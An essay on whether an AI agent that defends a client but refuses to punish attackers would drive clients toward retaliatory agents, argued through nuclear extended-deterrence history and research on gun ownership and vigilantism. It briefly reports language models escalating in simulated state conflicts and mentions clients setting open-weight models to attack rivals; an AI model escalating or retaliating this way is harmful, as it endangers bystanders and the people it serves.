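# When an AI protector will not punish: would its clients acquire agents that retaliate?

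## What does it mean for an AI protector to refuse to punish?

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker beforehand that it will not be worth it. Most of the theory comes from the study of states and their armies, but a version of the same problem now arises with AI agents (software built on AI models that acts for a user with little supervision). A firm can set an agent to guard its accounts, website or data, and whoever builds the agent has to decide what it may do to an attacker beyond keeping the attacker out. One option is to build an agent that refuses to punish, meaning that it blocks attacks, repairs the damage and reports what happened, but never harms the attacker in return. A familiar argument about military alliances suggests that this restraint could backfire, because people whose protector will not retaliate may look for one that will.

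### Protector, client and adversary

The protector is the party, usually an AI agent or the company that provides it, that undertakes to keep another party safe. The client is the user, firm or state that the protector serves. The adversary is anyone who might attack, cheat or extort the client.

Suppose a firm publishes a live feed of river levels, which flood wardens, anglers and insurers query. Its contract with the public body that pays for the sensors requires it to keep the feed open to anyone, without an account. An AI agent guards the feed. A competitor sells a paid version of the same data and wins customers whenever the free feed is slow, so it sends junk queries from thousands of rented addresses. The agent can cap the queries from each address and block the worst addresses. But it can't block everyone who degrades the feed without also blocking the public the feed is meant to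 serve, because the competitor's traffic looks like the public's.

The example is invented, but the setting is plausible. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect companies to deploy agents that use or manage shared resources, such as web services. They warn that without some way of governing these agents, the resources may be depleted or come under the control of a few powerful actors.

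### Denial, punishment and belief

The river-level firm can deter the competitor in two ways. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening to penalise the attacker afterwards, even if the attack succeeds. *What Deters and Why*, a RAND study for the US Army (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), adds that pure denial may be hard to tell from plain defence, and that most real strategies mix denial with punishment. NIPP (2025), an American defence think tank, lists the distinction among several that have "often served to confuse as much as they clarify". But it is the distinction that matters for a protector that will use denial and not punishment.

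A little arithmetic shows how the two fit together. Let *b* be what the adversary gains from a successful attack, *p* the chance of success and *k* the cost of trying. Let *c* be the harm that a punisher would do in return for the attempt, and *q* the chance, in the adversary's own estimate, that the punisher would really do it. Leaving everything else aside, the adversary attacks when

*p* × *b* > *k* + *q* × *c*.

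Denial lowers *p*, and punishment raises *q* × *c*. Suppose a day of outage is worth $1,000 to the competitor, an attempt costs $50, and the agent's blocking has cut the chance of success to one in ten. The expected gain is $100, so the attack still pays. Blocking alone would deter the attack if it cut the chance below one in twenty, but that may not be possible with an open feed. If the competitor also faces a threat of $2,000 in harm and gives it a 5% chance of being real, the expected cost rises to $150 and the attack no longer pays. At 1%, the expected cost is only $70, so the competitor goes ahead.

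Whether a threat works therefore depends on what the adversary believes. According to Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, the adversary must see both the capability and the will to carry out the threat, and must also trust that it will not be harmed if it holds back. People tend to forget this assurance. If the adversary expects to suffer the same harm whether or not it attacks, the threat gives it no reason to hold back. Mazarr and colleagues cite classic theorists who thought denial more persuasive than punishment because an attacker can see a defence but has to guess at the defender's intentions.

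Attackers find it harder to guess whether a threat will be carried out when it is made on someone else's behalf. Extended deterrence is a protector's threat to punish attacks on a third party, and Mazarr and colleagues describe it as typically more demanding than direct deterrence, the defence of oneself. Few attackers doubt that a country will fight for its own territory, but many have convinced themselves that it would abandon a distant friend. In their study of American commitments since 1945, Mazarr and colleagues found no failure of extended deterrence in which the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intent. That finding concerns large wars between states, but it is relevant to the alternative to a restrained agent, because an AI company that promised to punish attacks on its customers would be practising extended deterrence. The company would take on the cost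 and legal risk of each reprisal while the customer got most of the benefit, so an adversary might well wonder whether it would follow through.

### From blocking to hitting back

Between ignoring the competitor and wrecking its servers lie a number of intermediate steps, listed here roughly from mild to severe.

| Response | In the river-level example | Does a refusal to punish rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
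| Blocking | The agent caps or rejects junk queries | No |
| Repairing | The agent restores the feed and corrects bad readings | No |
| Recording evidence | The agent keeps logs that tie the queries to the competitor | No |
| Ending dealings | The firm stops selling the competitor its other data | Disputed |
| Reporting to authorities | The firm hands the logs to the police | No |
| Suing | The firm asks a court for an order or for damages | Disputed |
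| Damaging the attacker | The agent breaks into the competitor's machines or disables them | Yes |

Official advice to American organisations covers many of the milder responses to an attack. According to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*, the FBI's guidance from November 2026 includes cutting off an attacker's access after an account takeover, keeping essential services running during an attack, checking that systems are safe before restoring them, and reporting intrusions promptly.

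An AI protector that refuses to punish won't take steps meant to harm the adversary beyond what is needed to stop the attack and undo it. One rough test is whether the agent would still take a step if it did the adversary no harm. The agent would clearly still block an attack, but it would have no reason to disable the competitor's office network a week after the attack has ended.

Ending dealings with a competitor can be denial or punishment. If the competitor sends its junk queries through a customer account, closing that account is denial. Cancelling an unrelated contract is closer to a sanction, and whether a sanction counts as punishment depends on how broad a definition one accepts. Mazarr and colleagues give a narrow definition that limits deterrence to military threats and a broader one that includes economic sanctions and diplomatic exclusion. They class such non-military threats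 as largely punishment. They also cite the historian Paul Schroeder, who thought the threat of isolation and lost status was often highly effective among nineteenth-century European powers. An agent allowed to end dealings may therefore keep a good deal of power to punish, even if its maker doesn't call it punishment.

Lawsuits are a difficult case for a similar reason. A court order to stop the queries works like a block that a judge enforces, while a large award of damages hurts the competitor, which will fear it in advance. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) recounts how Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit has used civil lawsuits to take down botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The unit's 2013 action against the Citadel botnet drew criticism for harming innocent third parties, so going through the courts doesn't guarantee that bystanders are spared.

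Reporting looks more severe than ending dealings, since it can lead to prison, but it is compatible with refusing to punish. The agent hands over evidence and leaves it to someone with public authority to decide on a penalty. An agent's refusal to punish therefore removes only its own contribution to *q* × *c*. The threat of police action may still deter the adversary, though how much depends on the case.

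Hacking back, a victim's unauthorised entry into an attacker's systems or damage to them, is at the severe end of punishment. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act broadly forbids private parties to do it. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that opens a narrow exception in practice. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* describes a programme that lets vetted companies manipulate, disrupt or destroy the infrastructure of foreign cybercriminal groups, with written approval from the Justice and Homeland Security departments for each operation. KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) notes that the memorandum leaves the anti-hacking laws unchanged and that the government picks the targets. According to DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026), officials in mid-October were still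 moving to staff the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect participating firms. The programme would not help the river-level firm, because its adversary is a business competitor rather than a foreign gang on a government list.

### Why build an agent that will not retaliate?

There are three main reasons for an AI protector to refuse to punish. First, it may hit the wrong target. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile-defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard, after operators who had a minute to override it chose to trust it. Second, retaliation may escalate. Hammond and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which language models played the leaders of simulated states, and all five models tested showed some form of escalation even when they had peaceful options. Third, a machine that can make believable threats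 can use them for extortion as readily as for defence.

These reasons support restraint, but it is less clear that they justify never punishing anyone. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* distinguishes vengefulness, which values harm for its own sake, from punishment used to improve behaviour. It aims to reduce vengefulness without "making AIs incapable of deterrence". Hammond and colleagues likewise accept that a willingness to punish is critical to cooperation in many settings, and call vengefulness a crude instrument for this purpose. An agent that refuses all punishment avoids the dangerous, vengeful kind but also gives up punishment that could be useful.

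### The proliferation argument

Proliferation is the spread of the means of retaliation to parties that did not have them.

1. Denial leaves some attacks possible.
2. The protector's refusal to punish, once known, weakens deterrence, so adversaries attempt more of those attacks.
3. Clients notice, and can get a retaliatory agent, one that threatens to harm attackers and carries the threat out.
4. Clients prefer the retaliatory agent, even after counting what it costs them.
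5. The result is worse than if the original protector had been willing to threaten.

If all five premises hold, a developer who builds a restrained agent to reduce retaliation ends up causing more of it, by less careful agents. The objection depends most on the last premise. Without it, clients might still switch to retaliatory agents, but that would be no reason for the protector to start making threats.

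The claim that denial leaves gaps is hard to dispute. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that attackers using an automated tool sometimes went from picking a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. But the threat of punishment would not necessarily stop the attacks that defences miss.

Refusing to punish weakens deterrence only under two conditions. First, the adversary has to know about the refusal. With a commercial product this may be easy, since the competitor in the river-level example could buy the same agent and attack its own test server. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk accept that adversaries may offer worse deals to an AI that looks less spiteful, but they expect the effect to be fairly small, partly because other agents may lack information about what shapes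 the AI's preferences. Second, the adversary has to be open to threats. Mazarr and colleagues found that weakly motivated aggressors were easy to deter and intensely motivated ones were sometimes impossible to deter. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers the extreme case of a highly capable AI outside human control, which the promise of retaliation might not deter at all. Against such an adversary, a protector loses no deterrence by refusing to punish. The refusal would matter most against an adversary like the river-level competitor, who is motivated by money.

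Nobody appears to have tested the whole argument on AI agents. It comes from alliance politics, where the worry is that allies who doubt a nuclear guarantee will build their own weapons, and applying it to AI is an analogy. Mazarr and colleagues limit their study to states and leave aside the separate literature on deterring anyone else. At least one obvious difference is that an ally under a nuclear guarantee wonders whether its protector will keep a promise to punish an attacker, while the client of a non-retaliating agent never had that promise and may have chosen the agent knowing so.

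## Do allies who doubt a protector build their own weapons?

Since the early Cold War the United States has promised to defend its allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons, partly so that they would not want their own. The promise covers more than 30 allies and partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026). Several of them have doubted it. Doubt pushed some allies towards nuclear weapons, but most of those stopped before building a bomb. There is also evidence that a very strong promise can make people want their own weapons.

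### From doubt to an arsenal

Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, points out that no world government exists to make a protector keep its promise to an ally, and that written guarantees are often vague. Allies fear that help won't come in a crisis, which scholars call abandonment.

Nuclear weapons make this fear worse because a protector that keeps its promise may lose its own cities. Panda (2025), in *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation*, recalls that in 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States "would be ready to trade New York for Paris". If the Soviet Union could destroy New York in reply, an American president would have a strong reason not to defend Paris. France had tested its first bomb the year before, so de Gaulle was also defending a choice he had already made.

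Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, quotes a remark by Denis Healey, the British defence minister in the later 1960s, that a 5% credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, while the Europeans needed 95% to feel reassured. Suppose Soviet leaders valued a conquest at 1 and put the damage from nuclear retaliation at 100. A 5% chance of retaliation then gives them an expected loss of 5, which is more than the conquest is worth to them. But an ally wants to know whether anyone will come to its defence if deterrence fails, and a 5% chance doesn't reassure it. An ally may therefore start looking for other protection while its adversary is still deterred.

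The Congressional Research Service describes several ways an ally that doubts its protector can respond. It can ask the protector for more assurances. It can pursue latency, the technical means to develop a bomb without the bomb itself. Latency is a form of hedging, which means preparing to acquire a deterrent without yet doing so. Or the ally can develop nuclear weapons, alone or with other countries.

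These responses are hard to tell apart, because an ally can talk about building a bomb to get more assurances. In *Seeking the Bomb*, Vipin Narang distinguishes between debates about independent weapons that are meant to get stronger reassurance from Washington and debates that are meant as a real hedge against American withdrawal (quoted in Milan, *US security assurances and nuclear weapon proliferation*, 2024). The tactic can work. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, argues that great powers have an incentive to stop a weapons programme with sanctions where they can impose them, and with stronger guarantees where they can't. A politician who calls for a national bomb may therefore be bargaining, so public talk is weak evidence of a plan to build one.

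The protector can't solve the problem just by promising more. Lanoszka describes the standard dilemma, in which an ally that feels sure of support may take a harder line in its disputes and drag the protector into an unwanted war, while an ally that feels unsure may arm itself or strike first.

### Do guarantees stop the spread of the bomb?

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Bleek and Lorber tested the view, common among American policy makers but questioned by other scholars, that security guarantees keep allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. They combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concluded that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to proliferate. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire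 them, fits this conclusion. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), American guarantees were crucial in dissuading Cold War allies from pursuing their own nuclear programmes, and so allowed them to support the treaty.

Sukin describes the cross-country statistical studies as contradictory on whether and when guarantees replace a national arsenal. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered getting nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of the United States' fourteen NATO allies had considered it, compared with only one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance. Britain and France built bombs despite having American protection. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) describes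 guarantees as remarkably useful overall, but reports that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all moved some way toward nuclear weapons while under a guarantee.

These counts don't show that guarantees fail, because protectors tend to guarantee countries that face a serious threat, and those countries are the most likely to want a bomb. Suppose that 20 countries face a grave threat and 80 do not. Without a guarantee, 40% of the threatened countries and 5% of the others would start a weapons programme. If a protector guarantees the 20 threatened countries and halves their rate to 20%, four of them start a programme, and so do four of the 80 unprotected countries. The protected countries start programmes at four times the rate of the unprotected ones, even though the guarantee has prevented four programmes.

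Selection can also make guarantees look more effective than they are. A protector may choose allies that depend on it heavily and would have struggled to build a bomb anyway, or it may demand a pledge of restraint before it promises anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that during the treaty negotiations of the 1960s several allies sought additional assurances while pledging not to develop nuclear weapons. If Phillips is right that nuclear programmes can bring about stronger guarantees, then guarantees and programmes affect each other. Private bargains between governments are also much harder to adjust for statistically than the threats a country faces.

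The United States suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand in the 1980s after New Zealand changed its policies on nuclear weapons. New Zealand did not respond by building a bomb. It had no nearby enemy that would have made one worth having, so it had little reason to replace the American guarantee. Many customers of a non-retaliating AI agent may likewise have little reason to acquire one that retaliates, if they seldom face an attack that blocking can't handle.

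The link between doubt and weapons is easier to see in South Korea, which had a dangerous neighbour. Lanoszka recounts that between 1974 and 1976 the United States seemingly shut down a South Korean nuclear weapons programme and pressured the government into ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Then Jimmy Carter won the presidency after campaigning to withdraw all American ground troops from the country. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist proposed to the American ambassador that the United States give South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, since South Korea already had a defence treaty with the United States and American tactical nuclear weapons on its soil. The American nuclear promise was the same as before, and the only change was the plan to withdraw the troops.

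Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, and South Korea never acquired the bomb. Lanoszka builds his theory on episodes like this one. He thinks allies judge a nuclear guarantee mainly by the conventional troops stationed with them, and that a large, unilateral withdrawal turns ordinary worry into hedging or an active programme. The case supports Bleek and Lorber's view that guarantees matter. But the United States was also pressuring South Korea in the years it was protecting it, so we can't tell how much of South Korea's restraint came from the guarantee.

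### Promises and leverage

South Korea continued to violate nuclear safeguards, the rules meant to keep civilian material out of weapons, into the early 1980s, years after the United States had supposedly ended the programme. Lanoszka concludes from this and similar cases that "deterring nuclear weapons interest is easier than eliminating it". By the time an ally starts a programme, it has already decided that the guarantee is broken, and the protector has to repair its credibility while punishing the ally for doubting it.

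West Germany is the main case for the view that a promise of protection alone may not stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* studies the country's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969. In the usual model, a powerful protector prevents proliferation by offering security. Gerzhoy argues that the protector may also have to threaten to withdraw it, and that the United States thwarted West Germany's ambitions with this threat.

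Lanoszka finds it puzzling that a threat of abandonment could stop an ally from wanting a bomb when fear of abandonment is what made it want one. One possible answer is that the threat is conditional. The ally can keep its protector by giving up the programme, so it has much more to lose by arming than it would if it expected the protector to leave regardless. This answer only works if the ally still thinks the protection is worth having. Lanoszka puts more weight on the protector's economic and technological power. An ally that relies on the protector for trade or nuclear technology may give up the programme to protect its own welfare, even if it no longer trusts the military promise.

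Lanoszka and Nicholas Miller disagree about whether pressure on one ally deters others. By Lanoszka's account, Miller argues that American action against South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s showed other countries that they would face sanctions. Lanoszka doubts that the message reached many of them, because the United States acted quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, and both South Korea and Taiwan later resumed their nuclear efforts. He also calls South Korea an easy target because of the state of its nuclear programme, which makes it a poor guide to what pressure can do elsewhere.

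If leverage was a major reason most US allies didn't build nuclear weapons, the nuclear record is less encouraging for a restrained AI protector than it looks. The United States could offer an ally soldiers, trade and reactor technology, and could withdraw them. An AI company can close a customer's account, but a customer that is leaving for a retaliatory agent wouldn't mind much. The company would have more leverage over a customer that also relied on it for something else, such as data storage or payments.

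### Why France built a bomb and the others stopped

West Germany and South Korea shared de Gaulle's doubts about American protection, but of the three states only France ended up with an arsenal, so doubt can't explain the difference. Monteiro and Debs, in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that a state needs both willingness and opportunity. Willingness requires a grave threat against which no ally offers reliable protection. A willing state still has to get through the years between starting a programme and having a working weapon, when an adversary that sees the programme coming may attack.

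West Germany was badly placed to build its own weapons. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) examines why the United States failed to reduce its role in Europe during the early Cold War despite wanting to. It identifies West Germany's exposure to a preventive Soviet attack as a key reason, and rejects the popular explanations that the Europeans lacked resources or preferred to live cheaply off American protection. It argues that allies that understand the danger of a preventive attack will go to great lengths to frustrate a protector that tries to build up their strength to replace its own forces. In this case, the clients resisted becoming more self-reliant because the attempt might have started a war.

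France's relations with its protector also developed differently from West Germany's. The historians Badalassi and Gloriant write that France asserted its independence with increasing force from 1959 and left NATO's integrated command in March 1966, just as West Germany was deepening its strategic cooperation with the United States and Britain. They call France's sense of regained independence partly illusory, but West Germany, divided and without weapons under its own control, saw itself as dependent on others for its existence. France also had the technical means to stay independent. Lanoszka notes that France, unlike Britain, doesn't need American technological support to maintain its nuclear weapons.

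South Korea's nuclear work was easier to stop, and the United States was keen to do so. American agreements have continued to bar South Korea from reprocessing spent fuel, which is one way to get bomb material. West Germany and Japan gave up the bomb but kept the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, so they stopped at a more advanced point than South Korea did. Countries that stop can therefore differ greatly in how close they remain to a weapon.

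Much of what held these countries back would be missing for a client of an AI agent. The river-level firm could download an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's supervision, and set it to attack the competitor. It wouldn't need uranium or a decade of work, and the competitor might get no warning. For these reasons, clients may switch more readily than the nuclear record suggests. But the firm also has a far weaker motive, since it stands to lose some hours of service, while West Germany feared for its survival.

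### When a credible guarantee makes allies want the bomb

Lauren Sukin, a political scientist, has found that allies may also seek their own weapons when their protector seems likely to do too much, rather than too little.

Sukin points out that a war over an ally's security would probably be fought on or near the ally's territory. The ally would suffer most of the damage, so it may be more cautious than its protector. The protector has other reasons to be aggressive, because if it backs down over one ally, its other allies may lose faith in it and its adversaries may grow bolder. Shows of force and direct threats can make its promise to defend an ally believable, but they can also make war more likely. An ally that fully believes the promise may then fear what she calls unwanted use, and want its own weapons to gain a say over what the protector does.

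Sukin (2021), in *Yongusil 103*, summarises survey experiments that she ran in South Korea in 2018 and 2019. In the 2019 survey, 58% of respondents supported a national nuclear deterrent at baseline. Support rose to 71% among people told that the United States would very likely use nuclear weapons in response to a North Korean nuclear attack on the South. If guarantees simply replaced national weapons, support should have fallen. Describing the guarantee as highly credible also raised support compared with describing it as having low credibility.

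The survey contained some evidence on why. Most respondents expected the United States to drag their country into a war it could otherwise have avoided, and some said they wanted nuclear weapons to contain the United States. The effect was stronger among people who opposed using nuclear weapons, which fits a fear of escalation better than hawkishness. Sukin's mediation analysis, a statistical check on which beliefs account for an effect, also supported the unwanted-use explanation. She found that only a minority of respondents followed the conventional logic, in which a good guarantee reduces the wish for a bomb.

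She also asked about costs. Of the people who supported a national bomb, 72% still did after reading that sanctions would certainly follow, and 76% of all respondents had already expected sanctions. Sukin concludes that the costs do little to reduce support. That seems a little strong, since more than a quarter of supporters dropped their support, and reading about sanctions in a survey is much easier than living under them.

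She then repeated the test in Britain, which already has nuclear weapons and is unusually close to the United States. In a survey run from April 26 to May 19, 2021, she asked 1,233 people recruited online to consider a Russian attack on a NATO member. Sukin varied how credible the American guarantee was and asked about investment in the British military. Britain was a hard case for her theory because its public is relatively willing to use force and its government already has some influence over NATO's nuclear decisions. Even so, she found little sign that the guarantee was a substitute for Britain's own forces. Credible guarantees raised fears of a conflict driven by the United States and increased support for investing in British nuclear forces.

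Some British history is consistent with the survey. In 1954 Britain turned down an American call to intervene jointly in Indochina, largely because it feared China's response would lead to a global war. Winston Churchill worried that the Americans might lose patience and strike before Russia overtook them. The Marquess of Salisbury, a senior minister, thought that without thermonuclear weapons Britain could not influence the American government and stop it from leading the world into war. So at least some of the people who decided on the British hydrogen bomb wanted it partly to restrain the United States, their protector.

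Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Preventive Nuclearization*, accept the South Korean pattern but explain it differently. In a 2023 poll they analysed, 34.4% of South Koreans expected the United States to answer a North Korean nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and another 55.8% expected a non-nuclear military response. Only about a tenth expected no response, yet support for a national bomb was high. Kim and Jeong think people are worried about the future. People who expect a reliable protector to weaken may want to arm before it does. In a separate 2023 survey that the paper cites, 61.4% of South Koreans thought China was likely to overtake the United States as the leading power, though some of them expected it to take as long as 50 years.

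Kim and Jeong's poll found a correlation: concern about such shifts in power was significantly associated with support for nuclear weapons. Sukin assigned different information to different people and could see what changed, so her experiment is better evidence that credibility itself can raise support. Fear of decline could also be a cause, and both could easily be present in one country or one person. *East Asia's Alliance Dilemma* (2024) analyses a June 2023 survey across Australia, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan that points to a similar mix, with people worried about both abandonment and entrapment in a nuclear war.

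*Reassuring allies in times of crisis* reports a survey experiment in which nuclear and conventional military signals and diplomatic statements of support all made South Koreans feel safer from North Korean aggression. This need not contradict Sukin's work, because people who feel safer from North Korea may still want their own bomb. They could believe that American bombers deter the North and still worry about who decides when to use them.

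This evidence comes from surveys of the public, but governments decide whether to build nuclear weapons. Support is lower among South Korean foreign policy thinkers. *Breaking Bad*, a survey-based study of this group, found that only 34% thought their government should consider the nuclear option, though it predicts that support will increase dramatically if American commitments lose credibility. The evidence for the backfire effect is strongest for public opinion. There is no recorded case of an ally starting a nuclear programme solely because it trusted its protector too much, although Britain's hydrogen bomb comes closer than most.

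Still, Sukin's findings are a problem for the proliferation argument, which depends on the assumption that a protector keeps its clients by being willing to punish. An AI company that retaliated on behalf of thousands of customers would want a reputation for never letting an attack pass. The river-level firm might prefer to block the junk queries and settle the matter quietly, because its open feed would be the obvious target if the attacker struck back. If the firm couldn't trust the company to hold off, it would have a reason to leave. It might then choose a milder agent, or a retaliatory one under its own control. Sukin's respondents chose weapons under their own control.

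### What allies have done in 2025 and 2026

The American guarantee now faces a severe test. The nuclear posture reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022, official statements of US nuclear policy, all argued for strengthening extended deterrence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2025), an earlier edition of the briefing, quotes the 2022 review's statement that allies "must be confident" in American willingness and ability to deter the threats they face. The 2026 National Defense Strategy does not explicitly mention extended deterrence. In it, the United States expects allies to "take primary responsibility" for their own defence, with American support that is "critical but more limited".

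American weapons policy has moved in a different direction from these words. In the 2026 edition of the briefing, the head of US Strategic Command is quoted saying the United States wants to speed up the deployment of more theatre nuclear weapons, which are meant for use within a region. According to an NBC News report carried in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026), the Pentagon was drafting a strategy in August that stressed the possible use of shorter-range weapons in a regional war with China or Russia. An ally afraid of abandonment might welcome that, but on Sukin's theory, an ally afraid of fighting a nuclear war on its own soil might not.

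The US attitude toward allies having nuclear weapons has also wavered. *Friendly Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that Donald Trump, as a candidate in 2016, called Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons inevitable and possibly beneficial, while voicing concern about proliferation. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, had discussed the idea of allies acquiring nuclear weapons in his think-tank writings, but argued against it when he took office.

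Many Europeans have responded by looking for a second protector. Britain and France pledged closer nuclear coordination in the Northwood Declaration of July 2025. On March 2, 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, set out how France would enlarge its nuclear forces and what a European deterrent anchored by them might look like (Tabatabai and Drennan, 2026, *The Europeanization of Deterrence*). According to an August 2026 CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, the increase in French warheads is the first since 1992, and nine countries, including Germany and Greece, have joined the French scheme. These countries are adding a guarantee to the one they already have. The new one raises de Gaulle's old question again, this time about whether France would risk Paris to defend an ally.

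In June 2026 the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press warned in *Foreign Affairs* that vulnerable allies may soon rush to develop their own nuclear arsenals unless the United States reforms its guarantees, according to the Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026). But they consider an independent East European bomb unrealistic, according to Glavcom's *Ядерна парасолька США дала тріщину*, a Ukrainian summary of the article. Poland borders Russian territory and has a large army, but it has no suitable submarines and too little nuclear fuel to build an arsenal quickly. Lind and Press propose a form of shared control within NATO instead.

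Poland and the Baltic states have shown the most interest in an American plan to replace part of the US military presence in Europe with a nuclear deterrence programme. If Lanoszka is right that allies trust soldiers more than warheads, this is a poor exchange for them. The leaders of Lithuania and Finland have also moved closer to lifting bans on hosting nuclear weapons. So the allies nearest to Russia are mostly asking for more of their protector's weapons.

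The debate has gone further in South Korea. The Conversation's *Going nuclear?* (2026) reports that public support for a national bomb is at its highest level on record. According to Glavcom's summary, Lind and Press judge that the country already has the submarines, aircraft and mobile missiles for a deterrent and lacks only the warheads. They put North Korea's arsenal at 50 to 90 warheads, and expect American leaders to hesitate more as the North gains missiles that can reach American cities. In summer 2026 Trump ordered a reduction in joint military exercises with South Korea, calling the signal they sent to the North "totally inappropriate and hostile". The United States also opened talks on letting South Korea enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for peaceful purposes. If those talks succeed, they would loosen the restrictions that have kept South Korea further from a bomb than Japan.

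Japan's government has sent mixed signals. The German Marshall Fund's *Nuclear Chain Reaction* recounts that in March 2025, after Trump complained that Japan did not have to protect the United States in return, Japan's chief cabinet secretary publicly expressed confidence that America would meet its treaty obligations. Late that year, a new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, was reluctant to rule out changing the three non-nuclear principles, Japan's long-standing commitment to avoid nuclear weapons altogether. Officials in Canada and Sweden have also debated nuclear weapons.

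There is no public sign that any of these allies has decided to build nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that Japan and South Korea were both still reaffirming that they did not seek them. A CNBC report the following month reviewed developments in Europe and Asia and concluded that none of them "amounts to a decision to build a bomb". Public denials deserve some caution, since South Korea kept breaking safeguards for years after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could also take preparatory steps for a long time before it had to decide whether to build.

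Analysts disagree about what comes next. The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella Is Bent Not Broken* answers Lind and Press by arguing that the guarantee still exists, though it concedes that signals from Washington may have hurt it. Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a clearly stated guarantee backed by adequate forces reduces allies' nuclear ambitions despite its credibility problems. The situation they are judging is little more than a year old, and a nuclear programme usually takes longer than that. So far, allies who doubt the guarantee have mostly asked for more from the United States, turned to France, or moved a little closer to being able to build a weapon. Andrew Facini of the Council on Strategic Risks, quoted by CNBC, attributes their caution partly to the fact that a country can't build a nuclear deterrent without "immediately raising tensions and forcing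 adversaries to react".

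## Do people arm themselves when police or a group enforcer will not punish?

Users of AI agents resemble citizens more than states, because in many places a citizen who stops trusting the police can buy a handgun cheaply and legally. Research on how civilians protect themselves suggests that people arm themselves when they lose confidence in the authorities, but it is less clear that they do so because the authorities fail to punish.

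### Handguns in Detroit

Young, McDowall and Loftin (1987), in *Collective Security and the Ownership of Firearms for Protection*, tested whether people get guns when they lose confidence in the institutions that are supposed to protect everyone. In a 1979 survey of 644 people in Detroit, those with less confidence in the police and the courts were more likely to own a gun for protection, even after allowing for fear of crime and for social and economic background. They report this direct effect for white men, and only 219 of the respondents were men, so the finding rests on a small group.

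Courts punish burglars but don't stop burglaries in progress, so the link between distrust of the courts and gun ownership is the closest this research comes to the case of a protector that won't punish. But the link is only a correlation. Someone who grew up around guns may distrust the courts for reasons that have nothing to do with burglars.

In an earlier study of Detroit from 1951 to 1977, two of the three researchers compared the number of licences to buy handguns per 100,000 residents with three things that should affect confidence in collective protection: the violent crime rate, the number of uniformed police officers per 100,000 residents, and the 1967 riot. They controlled for income, age and the city's racial make-up. Detroiters bought more handguns when violent crime and disorder rose and when the police force shrank, and fewer when the opposite happened. The researchers expected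 people to resist or evade limits on handgun sales unless they felt safe without a gun.

This supports the general idea that people replace a protector they have lost faith in. It doesn't show which part of the protection they missed, because a larger police force prevents more crimes and also catches more criminals. The data also come from one city, over 27 years that included a major riot. The pattern was weaker across Illinois counties, where crime rates helped predict gun ownership only among women.

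A handgun's owner can use it to stop an intruder as well as to retaliate, and stopping an intruder is closer to denial than to punishment. A household that buys a handgun because the police arrive too late is making up for missing defence. Similarly, a customer whose AI agent fails to block attacks might look for an agent that blocks better before looking for one that retaliates.

### A police alarm in a South African township

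Vigilantism is a better match for retaliation, because a mob punishes a suspect it has already caught. It kills an average of two people a day in South Africa, according to *How the State Discourages Vigilantism* (Wilke, 2025). Many accounts blame ineffective police for vigilantism. To test this, Wilke worked with a South African non-profit that installs police alarms, and randomly assigned alarms to 100 of 250 homes in one police precinct. When someone presses the button, the alarm texts the household's name and location to officers at the local station.

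*How Does the State Replace the Community?* (Wilke 2023), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, reports that the township had few street names and a confusing system of house numbers. Of the residents without alarms, 55% thought the police would take more than two hours to reach an emergency or would never come. Almost half opposed prison even for vigilantes who had killed a suspect.

Wilke asked people whether, if their neighbours caught a suspect, they would argue for handing the person to the police, let others beat the person, or join in. After one month, willingness to take part averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 in homes not assigned an alarm, and was about a third (0.078) lower in homes assigned one. After eight months the difference was 0.012, which could easily be chance, but a reduction of 0.10 remained in households that had originally thought vigilantes ran little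 risk of arrest.

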